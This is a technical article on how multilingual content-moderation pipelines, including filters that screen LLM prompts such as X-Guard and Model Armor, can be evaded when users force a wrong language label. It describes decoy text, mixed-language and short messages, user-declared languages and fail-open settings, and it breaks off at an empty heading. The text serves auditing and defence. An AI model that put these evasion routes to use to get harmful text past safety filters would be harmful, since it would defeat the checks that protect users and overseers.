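# Deliberate misrouting through language detection in multilingual moderation systems

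## How a language detector decides what a moderation system reads

Multilingual content moderation checks messages in many languages for harm such as threats, harassment or hate speech. Many moderation systems detect a message's language, translate the message into English if necessary, and then run a check built for English, rather than using a separate check for each language. The language label therefore determines what text the check receives. If the label is wrong, the check may receive text in a language it was not trained on, or an English translation that does not match what the user wrote.

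Wrong labels are often accidental, because the language of some messages is hard to identify. A user can also cause one on purpose, hoping that a harmful message will pass, which is called deliberate misrouting.

### The parts of the pipeline

A translate-then-moderate pipeline translates non-English text into English before judging it. It consists of a language detector, a router, a translator and a moderation classifier.

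The language detector is a program that assigns a language label to a text, a task called language identification. Detectors typically compare the letter sequences or words in a message with patterns from sample text in each language they cover. For example, Amazon Comprehend, a commercial text-analysis service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), returns a language code with a score, such as "en" with about 0.98, according to AWS's *Dominant language* page. The score measures confidence that English is the dominant language, not how much of the text is English, so a pipeline that keeps only the top code treats a bilingual message as if it were all in one language.

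The router is the code that uses the label to pick a route, meaning one path through the pipeline. It may be only a few lines long. Google documented a routing rule in a 2020 specification for the Perspective API, its service for scoring the toxicity of comments. If the request carries a declared language (a label supplied with the text instead of one from a detector), the service uses it. Otherwise it uses the most likely detected language. Perspective uses the label to choose a scoring model, and the documented rule has no translation step, but it depends on the label in the same way. The rule matters partly because so many people relied on the service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. Perspective's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement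 and Transition Period*.

Under the same specification, the service returns an error if nobody declared a language and detection fails, or if it does not support the language. The message has then not been moderated, so the application that sent the request needs its own rule for handling it. A detector may also abstain when it cannot tell the language. Those messages need a fallback route, perhaps to a human reviewer or to a classifier that covers many languages.

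The translator takes the text and a source language, and produces English. In Amazon Translate, the caller can specify the source language or enter "auto", which makes the translator call Comprehend to determine it, according to AWS's *sourceLanguageCode* entry. A wrong label from the detector can therefore make the translator treat the text as the wrong language.

The last stage is the moderation classifier, the model that judges whether a text is harmful. A pipeline might need a translator before this stage because the classifier may not support the text's language. AWS's *DetectToxicContent* reference lists twelve valid language codes, for example, but its toxicity classifier currently supports only English. The caller must supply a language code with every request, and Spanish text sent with the code for English would still fit the documented format.

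Most classifiers return a score, which the system turns into an action. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes a common arrangement with two thresholds. If *s(x)* is the risk score for a post *x*, the system allows the post when *s(x)* is below a low threshold, flags it when *s(x)* is above a high one, and sends everything in between to review. Misrouting a message can therefore lead to the wrong action even if it changes the score only slightly, as long as the score crosses a threshold.

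### Why English is in the middle

Builders translate into English mainly because a classifier needs labelled examples, texts that people have marked as harmful or harmless, and English has more of them. The multilingual Jigsaw task, a widely used test set, tests classifiers on comments in Spanish, Italian, Turkish, French, Portuguese and Russian, but its training labels are for English, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026). For many smaller languages, a builder has no suitable labelled data at all. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta and two universities that compares moderation pipelines, gives this lack of data as the reason to consider translation and finds that translation often helps.

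The approach is also commercially convenient because a company can maintain one classifier and buy the translation. AWS's *Streamline Content Moderation Operations* page recommends Amazon Translate for moderating text across languages.

English classifiers are not always the best available. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested automated detection on tweets and found that it performed worse in English than in several other European languages, even though English has more resources. It performed worst in non-European languages, which builders have the most reason to translate. Dan and colleagues also warn that translation can alter or obscure toxic content, particularly in dialects and in text that mixes languages, and that the translator's errors carry over to the classifier.

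Moderation systems that translate messages usually send text labeled as English straight to the classifier, as the research system *X-Guard* (2025) does. Translation requires money or computing time for each message and adds a delay that a chatbot user may notice, and English text gains nothing from it. "English" is the most consequential label in the pipeline because it makes the system skip translation.

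### One sentence on three routes

Suppose that a user writes the Spanish sentence "El vaso está en la oficina", which means "The glass is in the office".

When the detector correctly labels the sentence as Spanish, the router sends it to the translator with Spanish as the source language. The translator produces "The glass is in the office". The classifier finds nothing harmful in the English sentence and lets it pass.

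Now suppose the detector labels the sentence English. The router does not send it for translation, so the classifier receives the original Spanish. This is **skipped translation**, a form of misrouting in which text that needed translation reaches the moderation classifier untranslated. The classifier will probably give a low score here too, and the sentence passes. The verdict is correct, but an English-only classifier had little basis for it and might have scored a Spanish threat just as low. Some classifiers can partly process other languages, so skipped translation does not always let harmful text through.

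In the third case the detector labels the sentence Portuguese. The router correctly sends it for translation, but with the wrong source language. Spanish and Portuguese share many words, but some words spelled the same way have different meanings. In Portuguese, "vaso" is usually a vase or a flowerpot and "oficina" is a workshop, so a translator that follows the label could produce "The vase is in the workshop". This is **wrong-source translation**, misrouting in which the system translates text as if it were in another language. A good translator may recover the Spanish meaning because the two languages are so close. When it does not, the result can still be fluent English, with no sign of the error.

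The sentence passes on all three routes, so misrouting is hard to detect in testing. A pipeline can repeatedly misroute harmless Spanish and still return the right answers. The fault appears only in the whole pipeline's miss rate (the share of harmful messages it passes as safe) and false alarm rate (the share of harmless messages it flags as harmful). Misrouting can raise either rate, because a mistranslation can erase an insult or create one.

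### Accidental misrouting

Language labels determine which people review a post, as well as which software processes it. When someone reports a post in Tagalog, Meta routes it to a Tagalog-speaking reviewer. A label that is wrong or too coarse can send the post to a reviewer who does not understand it.

Arabic posts may have been misrouted during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that Meta commissioned to study the episode, reported in September 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed Arabic content. BSR named two possible causes for Meta to investigate: its Arabic classifiers may have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and posts may not have gone to reviewers who knew the dialect. BSR did not establish how much either contributed. Meta was also short of Arabic and Hebrew reviewers at the time, and on peak days it had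 up to ten times the usual number of cases. In November 2024 Meta launched a system that detects the Arabic dialect of a post and gives priority to reviewers likely to understand it. Meta (2025) expects the system to reduce errors, but its update does not give error rates from before and after the change.

Sometimes a moderation system has no suitable route for a language. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation covers fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) retells the account of Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker who moderated TikTok videos in Kenya. His queue included videos in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and dozens of other languages he did not know. He usually left a video up if the pictures looked harmless and nobody had reported it, and took it down if many people had. This is one moderator's recollection, so it does not establish how common the practice was, but it shows that moderators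 who don't understand a video's language may rely on images and user reports instead.

Automated detectors have the same difficulty with ordinary material. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audited a moderation pipeline on 790 TikTok clips from a research dataset, and the pipeline's language-detection step gave no confident label for 74 of them, or 9.4%. The pipeline had been discarding the language labels it computed. The auditors kept them and treated the 74 clips as a separate group, since dropping those clips could have hidden a difference in how the system treats such content. The figure comes from videos, so it does not apply directly to typed messages, but it suggests that a fallback route may be used regularly even when nobody is trying to mislead the detector.

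Deliberate misrouting uses the same weaknesses as accidental misrouting. It differs in the user's intent, which a single message rarely reveals. Code-switching, the use of two or more languages in one message or sentence, is ordinary among bilingual speakers. *Translate, then Detect* lists it beside unusual spelling and deliberate obfuscation as a frequent feature of toxic text online. A system that treated every mixed message as an attack would punish many people for writing as they normally do. Moderation systems may already treat these people unevenly by accident, which is why *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* compares the action a pipeline takes on a post in English with its action on the same content in mixed Tamil and English.

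### What an adversary controls and needs

The adversary is a user who tries to get a harmful message past moderation by making the detector mislabel its language. This user controls the text but very little else, and cannot change the detector, the thresholds or the translator.

In some systems, users can also influence the declared language. Google Cloud's *Language Support* page describes a typical interface, in which the language is an optional parameter and the service detects the language if the request doesn't specify one. The application usually sets that parameter, but if it copies the value from a profile setting or a menu, the user has in effect chosen it. Under the Perspective rule, the declared language would then override the detector.

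The adversary also gets limited feedback. They normally learn whether the message passed, and perhaps how long the decision took, but not the language label or the classifier's score. Google designed Perspective to return both the languages it detected and the language it used, which helps developers find faults. However, an application that forwarded those fields to its users would give an adversary much better feedback than a refusal alone.

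The main constraint on the adversary is that the final reader, whether a person on a social network or a language model in a chatbot, must still understand the message. Text so distorted that no detector could label it is also likely to be useless as a threat or a request. This gives defenders some reason for optimism, because a classifier with language skills similar to the final reader's should in principle be able to understand the message too.

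A moderation filter and the language model behind it often handle different languages. The filter may screen both the user's prompts and the model's answers, as *LionGuard 2* (2025) can in services run by the Singapore government. If the filter relies on an English classifier and the model reads dozens of languages, the model can understand a Spanish request that skips translation, while the filter can make little sense of it. The same routing error would do little damage if the model knew only English, because the model could not act on the request. Replacing the model with a more capable one can therefore make an unchanged filter less adequate.

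If the filter misses a harmful request, the model may still refuse it, although Dan and colleagues report that safety training does not carry over evenly from one language to another. The filter on the answer may also catch the harmful content, unless it depends on the same detector and makes the same mistake. Some companies are also improving the language coverage of their moderation. On its page *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta claims that its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, where earlier ones covered about 80 languages, though a system can cover a language without moderating it accurately.

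### Four difficult types of input

Four types of input cause recurring trouble for language detectors, whether the user intends it or not.

- **Short text** gives a detector little evidence to work with, and AWS recommends at least 20 characters for its own.
- **Mixed-script or mixed-language text** includes code-switching and words in an unfamiliar script, such as "arigato", which the AWS detector does not recognise as Japanese when it appears in Latin letters.
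- **Closely related languages**, such as Indonesian and Malay or Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, have so much in common that a detector may confuse them even in ordinary, well-written text.
- **Decoy text** is harmless text in one language that a user adds so that the detector labels the whole message by it.

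## Tracing every route a message can take

An input that confuses the language detector does damage only if the message then takes a route that handles it badly, so an audit can begin by listing every route a message can take. For each route, the auditor records what text the moderation classifier reads and what happens when a step fails. The auditor can do this using only harmless sentences.

### The route table

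The table gives six routes to look for in a translate-then-moderate pipeline. A particular system may lack some of them or have others.

| Route | What the moderation classifier reads | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled English | The original text | Text in another language arrives untranslated, and no step reports an error. |
| Labelled as a supported language | An English translation | The translator may return an error or time out. If the label is wrong, it may translate from the wrong language and still report success. |
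| Labelled as an unsupported language | The original text, a poor translation or nothing | The service may return an error, which the application may treat as a pass. |
| Low confidence or abstention | Whatever the fallback route supplies | Without a fallback, the router may use the top label anyway or default to English. |
| Declared language | Text prepared as if the declaration were true | If the declaration switches detection off, nothing checks it. |
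| Several languages | Pieces translated separately, or the whole text under one label | Some pieces may arrive untranslated or badly translated. |

The code and configuration are better evidence for this table than a system diagram, which may leave out rarer routes. The auditor looks for every place the program reads the language label and follows each branch, including the default. Suppose a programmer sets the label to "en" at the start and lets the detector overwrite it. If the detector crashes, the label stays "en" and the message goes to the classifier untranslated. Nobody chose that route for failed detection, and a diagram would probably not show it.

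Each call to a detector, translator or classifier can succeed, return an error, time out or skip the text, and the application needs a rule for every outcome. When a check does not run, a system fails open if it lets the message through and fails closed if it blocks the message or holds it for review. Failing closed protects better against misrouting, but it can silence people whose language the system does not support, so a builder may want to choose between the two separately for each route.

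The detector, translator and classifier have separate lists of supported languages. If the translator's list includes a language that the detector's list lacks, the detector must abstain on text in that language or label it as another language, often a similar one. An auditor can find these gaps by comparing the lists before running any tests.

The auditor can then check the table by sending one harmless sentence, such as "El vaso está en la oficina", down each route in a test copy of the system. The sentence passes on every route, so the verdict can't show which route it took. The log therefore has to include the exact text the classifier received, and it should also include the language label, its score, and whether the label came from the detector or the caller.

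### The routes in X-Guard

The research system X-Guard is a useful example because its developers, at the University of New Haven, published both its design and its results. It screens the inputs and outputs of language models in 132 languages. Its first module detects the language and chooses the route. According to *X-Guard*, this module uses the open-source library langdetect. The module splits a message into sentences, or into groups of words where necessary, labels each piece by language, and joins neighbouring pieces with the same label into a block.

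The message then takes one of three routes:

- **English** goes straight to the evaluator, which is X-Guard's moderation classifier. This is a language model with three billion parameters that writes out an assessment before it labels the text safe or unsafe.
- **Another language** goes through a translator first. The developers started with mBART-50, an existing model that translates about 50 languages into English, and trained it further on machine-translated examples to extend it to 132.
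- **A mixture of languages**, if the module recognises it as one, also goes to the translator, which translates the pieces one at a time.

The diagram in the paper shows only the first two.

X-Guard's method should split the harmless message "El vaso está en la oficina. Please wash it before lunch." into a Spanish block and an English one. A detector that gave the whole message one label might label it English, leaving the Spanish untranslated. However, splitting a message gives the detector more pieces to label, with less text in each. If it labelled each piece correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would label every piece of a six-piece message correctly only about 74% of the time. Some of those errors would do little harm. For example, a Spanish piece labelled Portuguese would still go to the translator.

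Three rows of the route table are empty for X-Guard because the published design has no declared language, no confidence threshold and no separate path for languages outside the 132 it supports. Since the router distinguishes only between English and everything else, text in an unsupported language would presumably go to the translator, which would pass whatever English it produced to the evaluator. These gaps are understandable in what the developers call a proof of concept, but anyone adopting the design for a live service would need to fill them.

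A message can also skip translation. If langdetect labels a Nepali message as English, the evaluator receives the message in Nepali. The developers do not measure how well the evaluator handles untranslated text, but they mention that a model of the same size translated poorly in an early experiment across more than 100 languages, which suggests that the evaluator would struggle with many of them.

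### X-Guard's results by route

The developers tested the system on 500 chatbot responses in English and in translations into the 132 languages, about 65,000 texts in all. *X-Guard* reports 97.20% accuracy in English and 70.38% across the 132 languages.

Accuracy combines misses with false alarms, so an auditor needs the two separately. The system missed about 4% of unsafe texts in English and 35% in the other languages (recall of 0.96 and 0.65). The false alarm rate was also higher in the other languages, at 23% compared with about 1% in English. Changing the evaluator's threshold could not fix both problems, because a stricter setting would catch more harmful texts but also flag even more harmless ones.

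The English texts and the translations had the same content, so harder subject matter does not explain the drop. The developers traced low scores in several languages to translation failures. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The developers' translator averaged 39.72 for languages that mBART-50 already covered and 19.07 for the ones they added. Some meaning may also have been lost earlier, when the developers translated the English responses to create the test.

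The detector may also account for part of the drop. Every test text went through it, so its errors are included in the 35%. But the evaluation scores only the translations and the final safety labels, not the language labels, so a reader cannot tell how many misses came from misrouting. A builder could find out by running the same texts twice, once with the detector's label and once with the known language instead. The difference between the two miss rates would measure the effect of the detector's mistakes.

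The figures may also be optimistic for ordinary messages, because chatbot responses are usually longer than chat messages and so give a detector more evidence. The correct answers are uncertain too, because they came from a panel of automated judges that the developers did not check against human reviewers. The panel counted a text as unsafe if at least two judges agreed.

Performance on the translated route varied widely between languages. In its developers' tests, X-Guard was more accurate in Hindi than Llama Guard 3 8B, a Meta moderation model that reads several languages directly (84.97% against 72.80%). It was less accurate in French (70.40% against 87.20%) and about ten points behind in Spanish. The translator, mBART-50, covered French and Spanish from the start, so original coverage did not guarantee good moderation. An auditor should therefore split the "supported language" row of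 the route table into one row for each language with substantial traffic.

X-Guard did better on prompts that mixed languages. On 100 such prompts, half of them safe, it was 83% accurate, against 62% for Llama Guard 3 8B. With so few prompts, X-Guard's true accuracy on this kind of text could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 89%, but the gap between the systems is too large for chance to easily explain. But the comparison favours X-Guard in two ways. The prompts used Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese, none of which is among Llama Guard 3's eight officially supported languages. The developers also designed X-Guard's routing module to recognise prompts of this type, so the result may not carry over to everyday code-switching, where the language can change mid-sentence.

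*X-Guard* lists the chain of models as a limitation because the translator adds a point of failure that an evaluator working alone would not have. The routing module is another point of failure, because even a perfect translator cannot translate a message that the module doesn't send to it.

### Declared languages in Google's Model Armor

X-Guard always runs its own language detection, whereas Model Armor also accepts a declared language. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* says the service screens language models' prompts and responses for risks such as harassment, dangerous content and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

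Two fields control how Model Armor handles language, according to Google Cloud's *MultiLanguageDetectionMetadata* reference. The first, `enableMultiLanguageDetection`, turns on detection for multilingual text. The second, `sourceLanguage`, is optional and declares the prompt's language. If detection is on and the caller leaves `sourceLanguage` empty, Model Armor detects the language. If the caller fills it in, Model Armor uses that value and does not run detection.

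Until February 27, 2026, Model Armor instead compared the declared language with the one it detected and skipped the request if they differed, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. An application that failed open on skipped requests would have let such a message through unscreened. Model Armor now screens the message, but possibly as the wrong language, and it no longer makes the comparison that could reveal a mismatch.

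A wrong declaration could also affect translation. A release note from March 5, 2026 mentions an improved "translation process" for non-English requests, so Model Armor evidently translates at least some text. The reference for the two fields does not explain how that process uses the declared language, so an auditor would have to test, with harmless text, whether a Spanish prompt declared as English skips translation. Even if it does, the filters might still catch harmful content. Google Cloud tested its main content filters in nine languages, including Spanish, and warns that quality may vary in others.

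#### If users can set the language

If an application fills `sourceLanguage` from a language menu, the user controls the label and no detector checks it. Most of the resulting errors would be accidental. For example, a Spanish speaker who keeps the menus in English would send every Spanish message with an English label. But someone could also misroute a message deliberately by choosing a different language from the menu. This possibility follows from the rule in Google's documentation, which reports no misuse of the field. The effect on the filters' miss rate is unknown.

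The simplest remedy is to leave `sourceLanguage` empty unless the application has good evidence of the language. An application that needs the field could run its own detector and, if the result differs from the declared language, treat the message as low-confidence and send it to a fallback route instead of skipping it.

Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* guide recommends declaring a language for more accurate results, and a correct declaration removes the risk of a detection error. This could help most with short replies. Model Armor inspects each prompt separately, without the conversation history, so a one-word answer in a long Spanish conversation gives its detector very little evidence. The application has the earlier messages and could declare Spanish, but that declaration would be wrong whenever the user switched languages.

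The guide's example may contain an error. It sets the source language to "jp", but the field accepts ISO 639 codes, and the two-letter code for Japanese is "ja" ("JP" is the country code for Japan). The guide does not explain what Model Armor does with an unrecognised code. It might reject the request, ignore the field or process the text incorrectly. Each of these is a different route, so an auditor should include an invalid code among the test cases.

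#### Routes set outside the request

Besides setting the language fields in a request, a builder can switch on multi-language detection in a Model Armor template, a stored set of filters and thresholds, according to Google Cloud's reference for programmers. The template matters when an application reaches Model Armor through other software. For example, Bifrost, a gateway between applications and AI services, sends Model Armor the text without any language settings, so the template determines whether detection runs. Someone who read only the application's code would not see that setting.

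Where data is processed can also change the route. Some customers require Model Armor to process data within a particular country or jurisdiction. Under that restriction, multi-language detection is unavailable in eight regions, located in Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada and Brazil, according to Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region*. A company that moved its moderation from a European region to the one in Japan could lose language detection where it expected more Japanese text. Customers can lift the restriction to regain the feature, but their data may then leave the jurisdiction.

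The auditor also has to follow the result back to the application. Model Armor reports separately whether each filter ran and whether it found a match. Google Cloud notes that a server error or permission problem can cause a filter to be skipped, so an application should not treat the absence of a match as proof that the filter ran. Even a match does not always stop a message. In "inspect only" mode, Model Armor records the violation and lets the message continue. In "inspect and block" mode, it returns a verdict, and the calling software has to do the blocking. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, offers a `fail_open` option in its Model Armor component that lets prompts through even after Model Armor flags them.

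#### How other services compare

The "declared language" row also matters for the Perspective API and Amazon's DetectToxicContent. Perspective gives a declared language the same priority as Model Armor does, but it returns an error for an unsupported language, which the application can catch. DetectToxicContent requires a declared language with every request, so that row covers the only route a message can take. In each case the auditor needs to find out whether the application gets the value from a detector, a fixed setting or the user.

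### Calculating the miss rate

Once the routes are listed, the auditor can estimate how much each one contributes to the pipeline's miss rate. The formula is a weighted average:

*M* = Σ *p(r)* × *m(r)*

Here *M* is the miss rate of the whole pipeline, *p(r)* is the share of harmful messages that take route *r*, and *m(r)* is the share of those messages that pass as safe. The sum covers all routes, and the shares *p(r)* add up to 1. An auditor must calculate *p(r)* from harmful messages rather than all traffic, because harmful messages may take the routes in different proportions from other messages. The same formula gives the false alarm rate if *p(r)* is the share of harmless messages that take route *r* and *m(r)* is the share of those messages that the route flags.

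Suppose that 80% of the harmful messages on a service are in English and 20% are in other languages, in the same proportions as in X-Guard's test. With X-Guard's miss rates of 4% for English and 35% for other languages, the overall miss rate is 0.80 × 4% + 0.20 × 35% = 10.2%. This overall figure hides the fact that more than two thirds of the misses are non-English messages.

The formula treats misrouting as another route. If a detector mislabels 2% of harmful messages, and the pipeline misses 30% of those on the right route and 90% of those on the wrong one, the overall miss rate is 0.98 × 30% + 0.02 × 90% = 31.2%. Misrouting adds only 1.2 percentage points, so a builder who looked at this average might reasonably decide to work on something else.

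The calculation assumes that the people sending harmful messages do not influence the label. If an adversary can always force the wrong route, the system misses 90% of their messages. If they succeed half the time, it misses 60%. The detector's 98% accuracy does not limit either figure, because it was measured on a particular collection of texts and an adversary may choose very different ones.

The next table compares two improvements: a detector that makes half as many mistakes, and a wrong route that misses fewer messages. All the numbers are assumed, and the miss rate on the right route is 30% throughout.

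| Case | Share of messages on the wrong route | Miss rate on the wrong route | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline, ordinary errors | 2% | 90% | 31.2% |
| Better detector, ordinary errors | 1% | 90% | 30.6% |
| Better wrong route, ordinary errors | 2% | 40% | 30.2% |
| Original pipeline, adversary always forces the wrong route | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Better wrong route, adversary always forces it | 100% | 40% | 40% |

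For ordinary errors, improving the detector and improving the wrong route reduce the miss rate by about the same amount, roughly one percentage point or less. Against the adversary, improving the wrong route, perhaps with a classifier that can read untranslated text, reduces the miss rate from 90% to 40%. A better detector helps only if it makes the wrong route harder to force, and its average accuracy doesn't measure that.

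A detector that mislabels 2% of messages overall might still mislabel 20% of those in a less common language. With the same assumed miss rates, the pipeline would then miss 42% of harmful messages in that language, even without an adversary. Other speakers of the language would usually be the people most exposed to those messages.

An adversary does best by using the route with the highest miss rate among those they can reach. A builder can lower that maximum rate by improving the worst route or closing it off, for example by no longer letting users declare a language.

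## What happens when a translator is given the wrong language

The damage from a wrong language label depends on how the translator uses the label. Some systems use it to choose which model processes the text. Others rely mainly on the text itself, so a wrong label may change little.

### How translators receive the source language

Some translation systems have a separate model for each pair of languages. The label determines which model is used, so a Spanish message labelled Portuguese goes to a model trained only on Portuguese and English. Some of the meaning may survive because Spanish and Portuguese share words. A Tamil message given the same label would probably come out as nonsense, because the model's vocabulary may not include the Tamil script. A wrong label should therefore matter most in this design, although this is inferred from how the models work rather than measured.

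Other systems use one model for many languages and attach a language tag, a short code for the source or target language, to the text. Orten, Shurtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Language Tag Injection Improves Zero-Shot Translation Performance*, call tagging the de facto standard for multilingual translation. In NLLB, a Meta model that covers about 200 languages, the source tag goes before the text, according to Hugging Face's *NLLB* page. In the original mBART it goes at the end, but in its successor mBART-50, on which X-Guard's developers built their translator, it goes before the text.

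The software around the model can also cause tagging errors. Hugging Face's widely used library defaults to English as NLLB's source language, so a programmer who forgot to change this setting would tag every message as English. Until April 2023, the library put even correct source tags at the wrong end of the text by default.

Models can often translate without a tag naming the source language. Wicks and Duh (2022), in *The Effects of Language Token Prefixing for Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained some models with source and target tags and others with only target tags. They tested translation into English from ten languages, including Indonesian and Malay. The two kinds of model never differed by more than 0.7 BLEU for any language, and neither was consistently better. The models without source tags had evidently learned to identify the language from the text. *Adapting to Non-Centered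 Languages for Zero-shot Multilingual Translation* (2022) also removed the target tags, and some of its models improved slightly on language pairs they had seen in training.

However, a missing tag is different from a wrong one. A model trained without source tags can't depend on them, but a model trained on correct tags might follow a false one, and neither experiment tested that case. The nearest example comes from a different task, correcting informal spelling. *Sequence-to-Sequence Lexical Normalization with Multilingual Transformers* (2021) describes an mBART model that received the phrase 'Why Germany says "nein"' with the code for German. It should have left the English words in English, but it returned 'Warum Deutschland sagt "nein"'. The tag may have overridden the evidence of the words. But the input and output share a language in that task, so the model may have treated the tag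 as an instruction to write German.

A prompt asking a large language model (LLM) to translate usually names the source language, as in "translate from Spanish into English". Test results are mixed on whether this helps. *Prompting Large Language Model for Machine Translation* (2023) got its best overall results from a plain template that named both languages. *BLOOM* (2022), which introduced an open multilingual LLM, found that a prompt naming only the target language did better than a short one naming both. Those two prompts also differed in wording, so the source name may not explain the gap. Both studies used older models, and neither tested a wrong language name. A builder who wants to reduce the effect of detector errors could leave the source language out of the prompt and measure whether translation gets worse.

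Without a label, the translator has to identify the language itself, and it may not do this well. *English Please* (2025) tested seven translation systems on software bug reports. AWS's translator identified the source language most accurately, at 47%, and the LLMs scored about 40%. Precision and recall were higher, between 0.66 and 0.76, so accuracy alone may make the systems look worse than they were. Bug reports also contain code and error messages, which chat messages rarely do, so the results might be different for chat.

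### What the translator may return

"Kelas ini percuma" is an ordinary sentence in both Malay and Indonesian. In Malay it means "This class is free", but in Indonesian "percuma" usually means "pointless", so the sentence is a complaint about the class.

Suppose a Malay speaker writes "Kelas ini percuma. Sila datang esok" ("This class is free. Please come tomorrow"), and the detector labels it Indonesian. The table shows invented examples of what the translator might return.

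| Output | Example | What it does to the moderation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct translation | "This class is free. Please come tomorrow." | The wrong label does no harm. |
| Wrong meaning | "This class is pointless. Please come tomorrow." | The classifier may flag an insult nobody wrote, or miss a real one. |
| Copied text | "Kelas ini percuma. Sila datang esok." | It receives untranslated text, as in skipped translation. |
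| Partial translation | "This class is free. Sila datang esok." | It can judge only the English part reliably. |
| Fluent but unrelated text | "The museum opens at nine on Sundays." | It judges a message the user did not send. |
| Empty output | (nothing) | It may return an error or a low score. |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't translate this." | It judges the refusal, which is harmless. |

A translator given the wrong language can still translate correctly if that language is close to the right one. Researchers who study dialects often have to use an approximate label. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (2023), for example, used the closest available tag where it could. *CODET* (2023) tested NLLB on Swiss German from 18 regions, and the largest version scored between 45 and 47 BLEU in all of them. No single tag could have fitted every regional variety exactly,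 so the model evidently tolerated some mismatch. But a good average score can hide the kind of error that matters most to moderation. Replacing "free" with "pointless" changes only one word, so it may barely lower a BLEU score.

Translators sometimes copy text even when the language label is right. Bawden and Yvon (2023), in *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model*, gave BLOOM prompts that correctly named both languages. A language detector found that 47 of 3,003 French sentences and 29 of 2,507 Hindi sentences stayed in the source language instead of being translated into English. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut those counts to 22 and 2. These baseline rates, between 0.1% and 1.6%, don't measure how much a wrong label would add.

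Partial translation can hide harmful text by leaving words in the original language or by dropping them. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (2024) reports that NLLB tends to skip sentences when it translates whole paragraphs, and recommends translating one sentence at a time. A threat in a skipped sentence never reaches the classifier. NLLB also tends to add content when it translates short phrases such as names, dates and places.

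Researchers call fluent output that is unrelated to the source a hallucination. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) describes how a small change to an English sentence about a party election produced a Chinese sentence about who may delete comments. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports that hallucinations are rare on clean text. They may be more common on chat messages, with their misspellings and mixed languages. In *CoVoSwitch*, Kang (2024) tested two multilingual translators on artificial mixed-language sentences and found that they sometimes added words that appeared in neither original sentence.

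A hallucinated translation, unrelated to the original, is the hardest failure to notice because it can be grammatical English of a normal length. An empty output is obvious, copied text matches the input, and a refusal usually contains familiar phrases. If the hallucination is a harmless sentence about a museum, the classifier may correctly give it a low score, and a reviewer who reads only English would agree. The error can be found only by comparing the translation with the original.

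#### Why a refusal is not a safe verdict

An LLM may refuse to translate a message because it does not understand the language. *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation* (2024) records this as a category of error. An LLM may also refuse because of the message's content, as *Translate, then Detect* found with toxic text. In both cases, the translator returns a polite refusal in English and the service reports success. If the pipeline passes that refusal to the classifier, the original message will probably get through.

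This is a routing failure, because the classifier never received the message. It is also likely to let through some of the worst messages if the model refuses more often when a message is more clearly harmful and the system treats refusals as safe.

It is better to treat a model's refusal to translate as a failed translation and send the original message to the fallback route. Treating every refused message as harmful would penalise people who write in languages the model handles poorly and people who quote abuse to report it. The log should record refusals separately from the classifier's verdicts, so that an auditor can see which languages they affect.

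### Checking the translation before moderation

The translator can report success for most of these failures, so the pipeline needs to check the output before passing it to the classifier.

#### Output language

The simplest check is to run a language detector on the translation and confirm that it is in English. This should catch most messages that the translator copied in full instead of translating. It won't catch refusals or unrelated text, which are usually in English.

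A language detector may also miss partial translations. *Improving Multilingual Translation by Representation and Gradient Regularization* (2021) replaced random words in correct translations with words from other languages and found that fastText, a common detector, was somewhat robust to this. That robustness helps identify a sentence's main language, but it also means that a single untranslated insult may not change the label.

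Accuracy can also be low on very short outputs. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025), NLLB's detector was correct 80% of the time on a sample of short, sometimes mixed-language outputs from a model's intermediate layers. A label counted as correct if it matched the language of any word in the output. Complete English sentences should be easier to identify.

#### Copied text

A pipeline can measure copying as the share of words in the output that also appear in the source:

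*C* = *c* / *n*

Here *n* is the number of words in the output and *c* is how many of them also occur in the original. In the partial translation above, three of the seven words are copied, so *C* is 43%. A fully copied message scores 100%.

Names and brands raise the score even though they aren't errors, and short messages may contain little else. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) avoids this by asking an LLM to look for untranslated passages while ignoring names and specialist terms, which takes more computation than counting words. Neither method catches a sentence that the translator dropped, because nothing of it appears in the output.

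Copying can also mislead a builder who compares translators by their BLEU scores. When Kang replaced Estonian input with mixed Estonian and English, one translator, M2M-100, scored 4.1 points higher on a version of BLEU but 13.8 points lower on COMET, a neural model that predicts human ratings. The mixed sentences already contained many of the correct English words, so copying them probably increased the word overlap that BLEU measures, even though the translation as a whole was worse.

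#### Length

An output much shorter than the source may be missing a sentence, and a much longer one may contain invented text. Researchers already limit output length to stop overlong translations. *HalOmi* (2023), a collection of translations that people checked for hallucinations and omissions, limited output to three times the source length plus five tokens (words or pieces of words). *Retrieving Examples from Memory for Retrieval Augmented Neural Machine Translation* (2024) cut off BLOOM's output at 1.5 times the source length in characters, which affected about 5 to 10% of sentences.

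That percentage measures how often the limit applied, not how often it was right. Normal length also varies between languages, since a few Chinese characters can become a long English sentence. A moderation system should flag text of unusual length instead of cutting it, because it might cut the harmful part. An unrelated sentence of ordinary length would still pass this check.

#### Estimated quality

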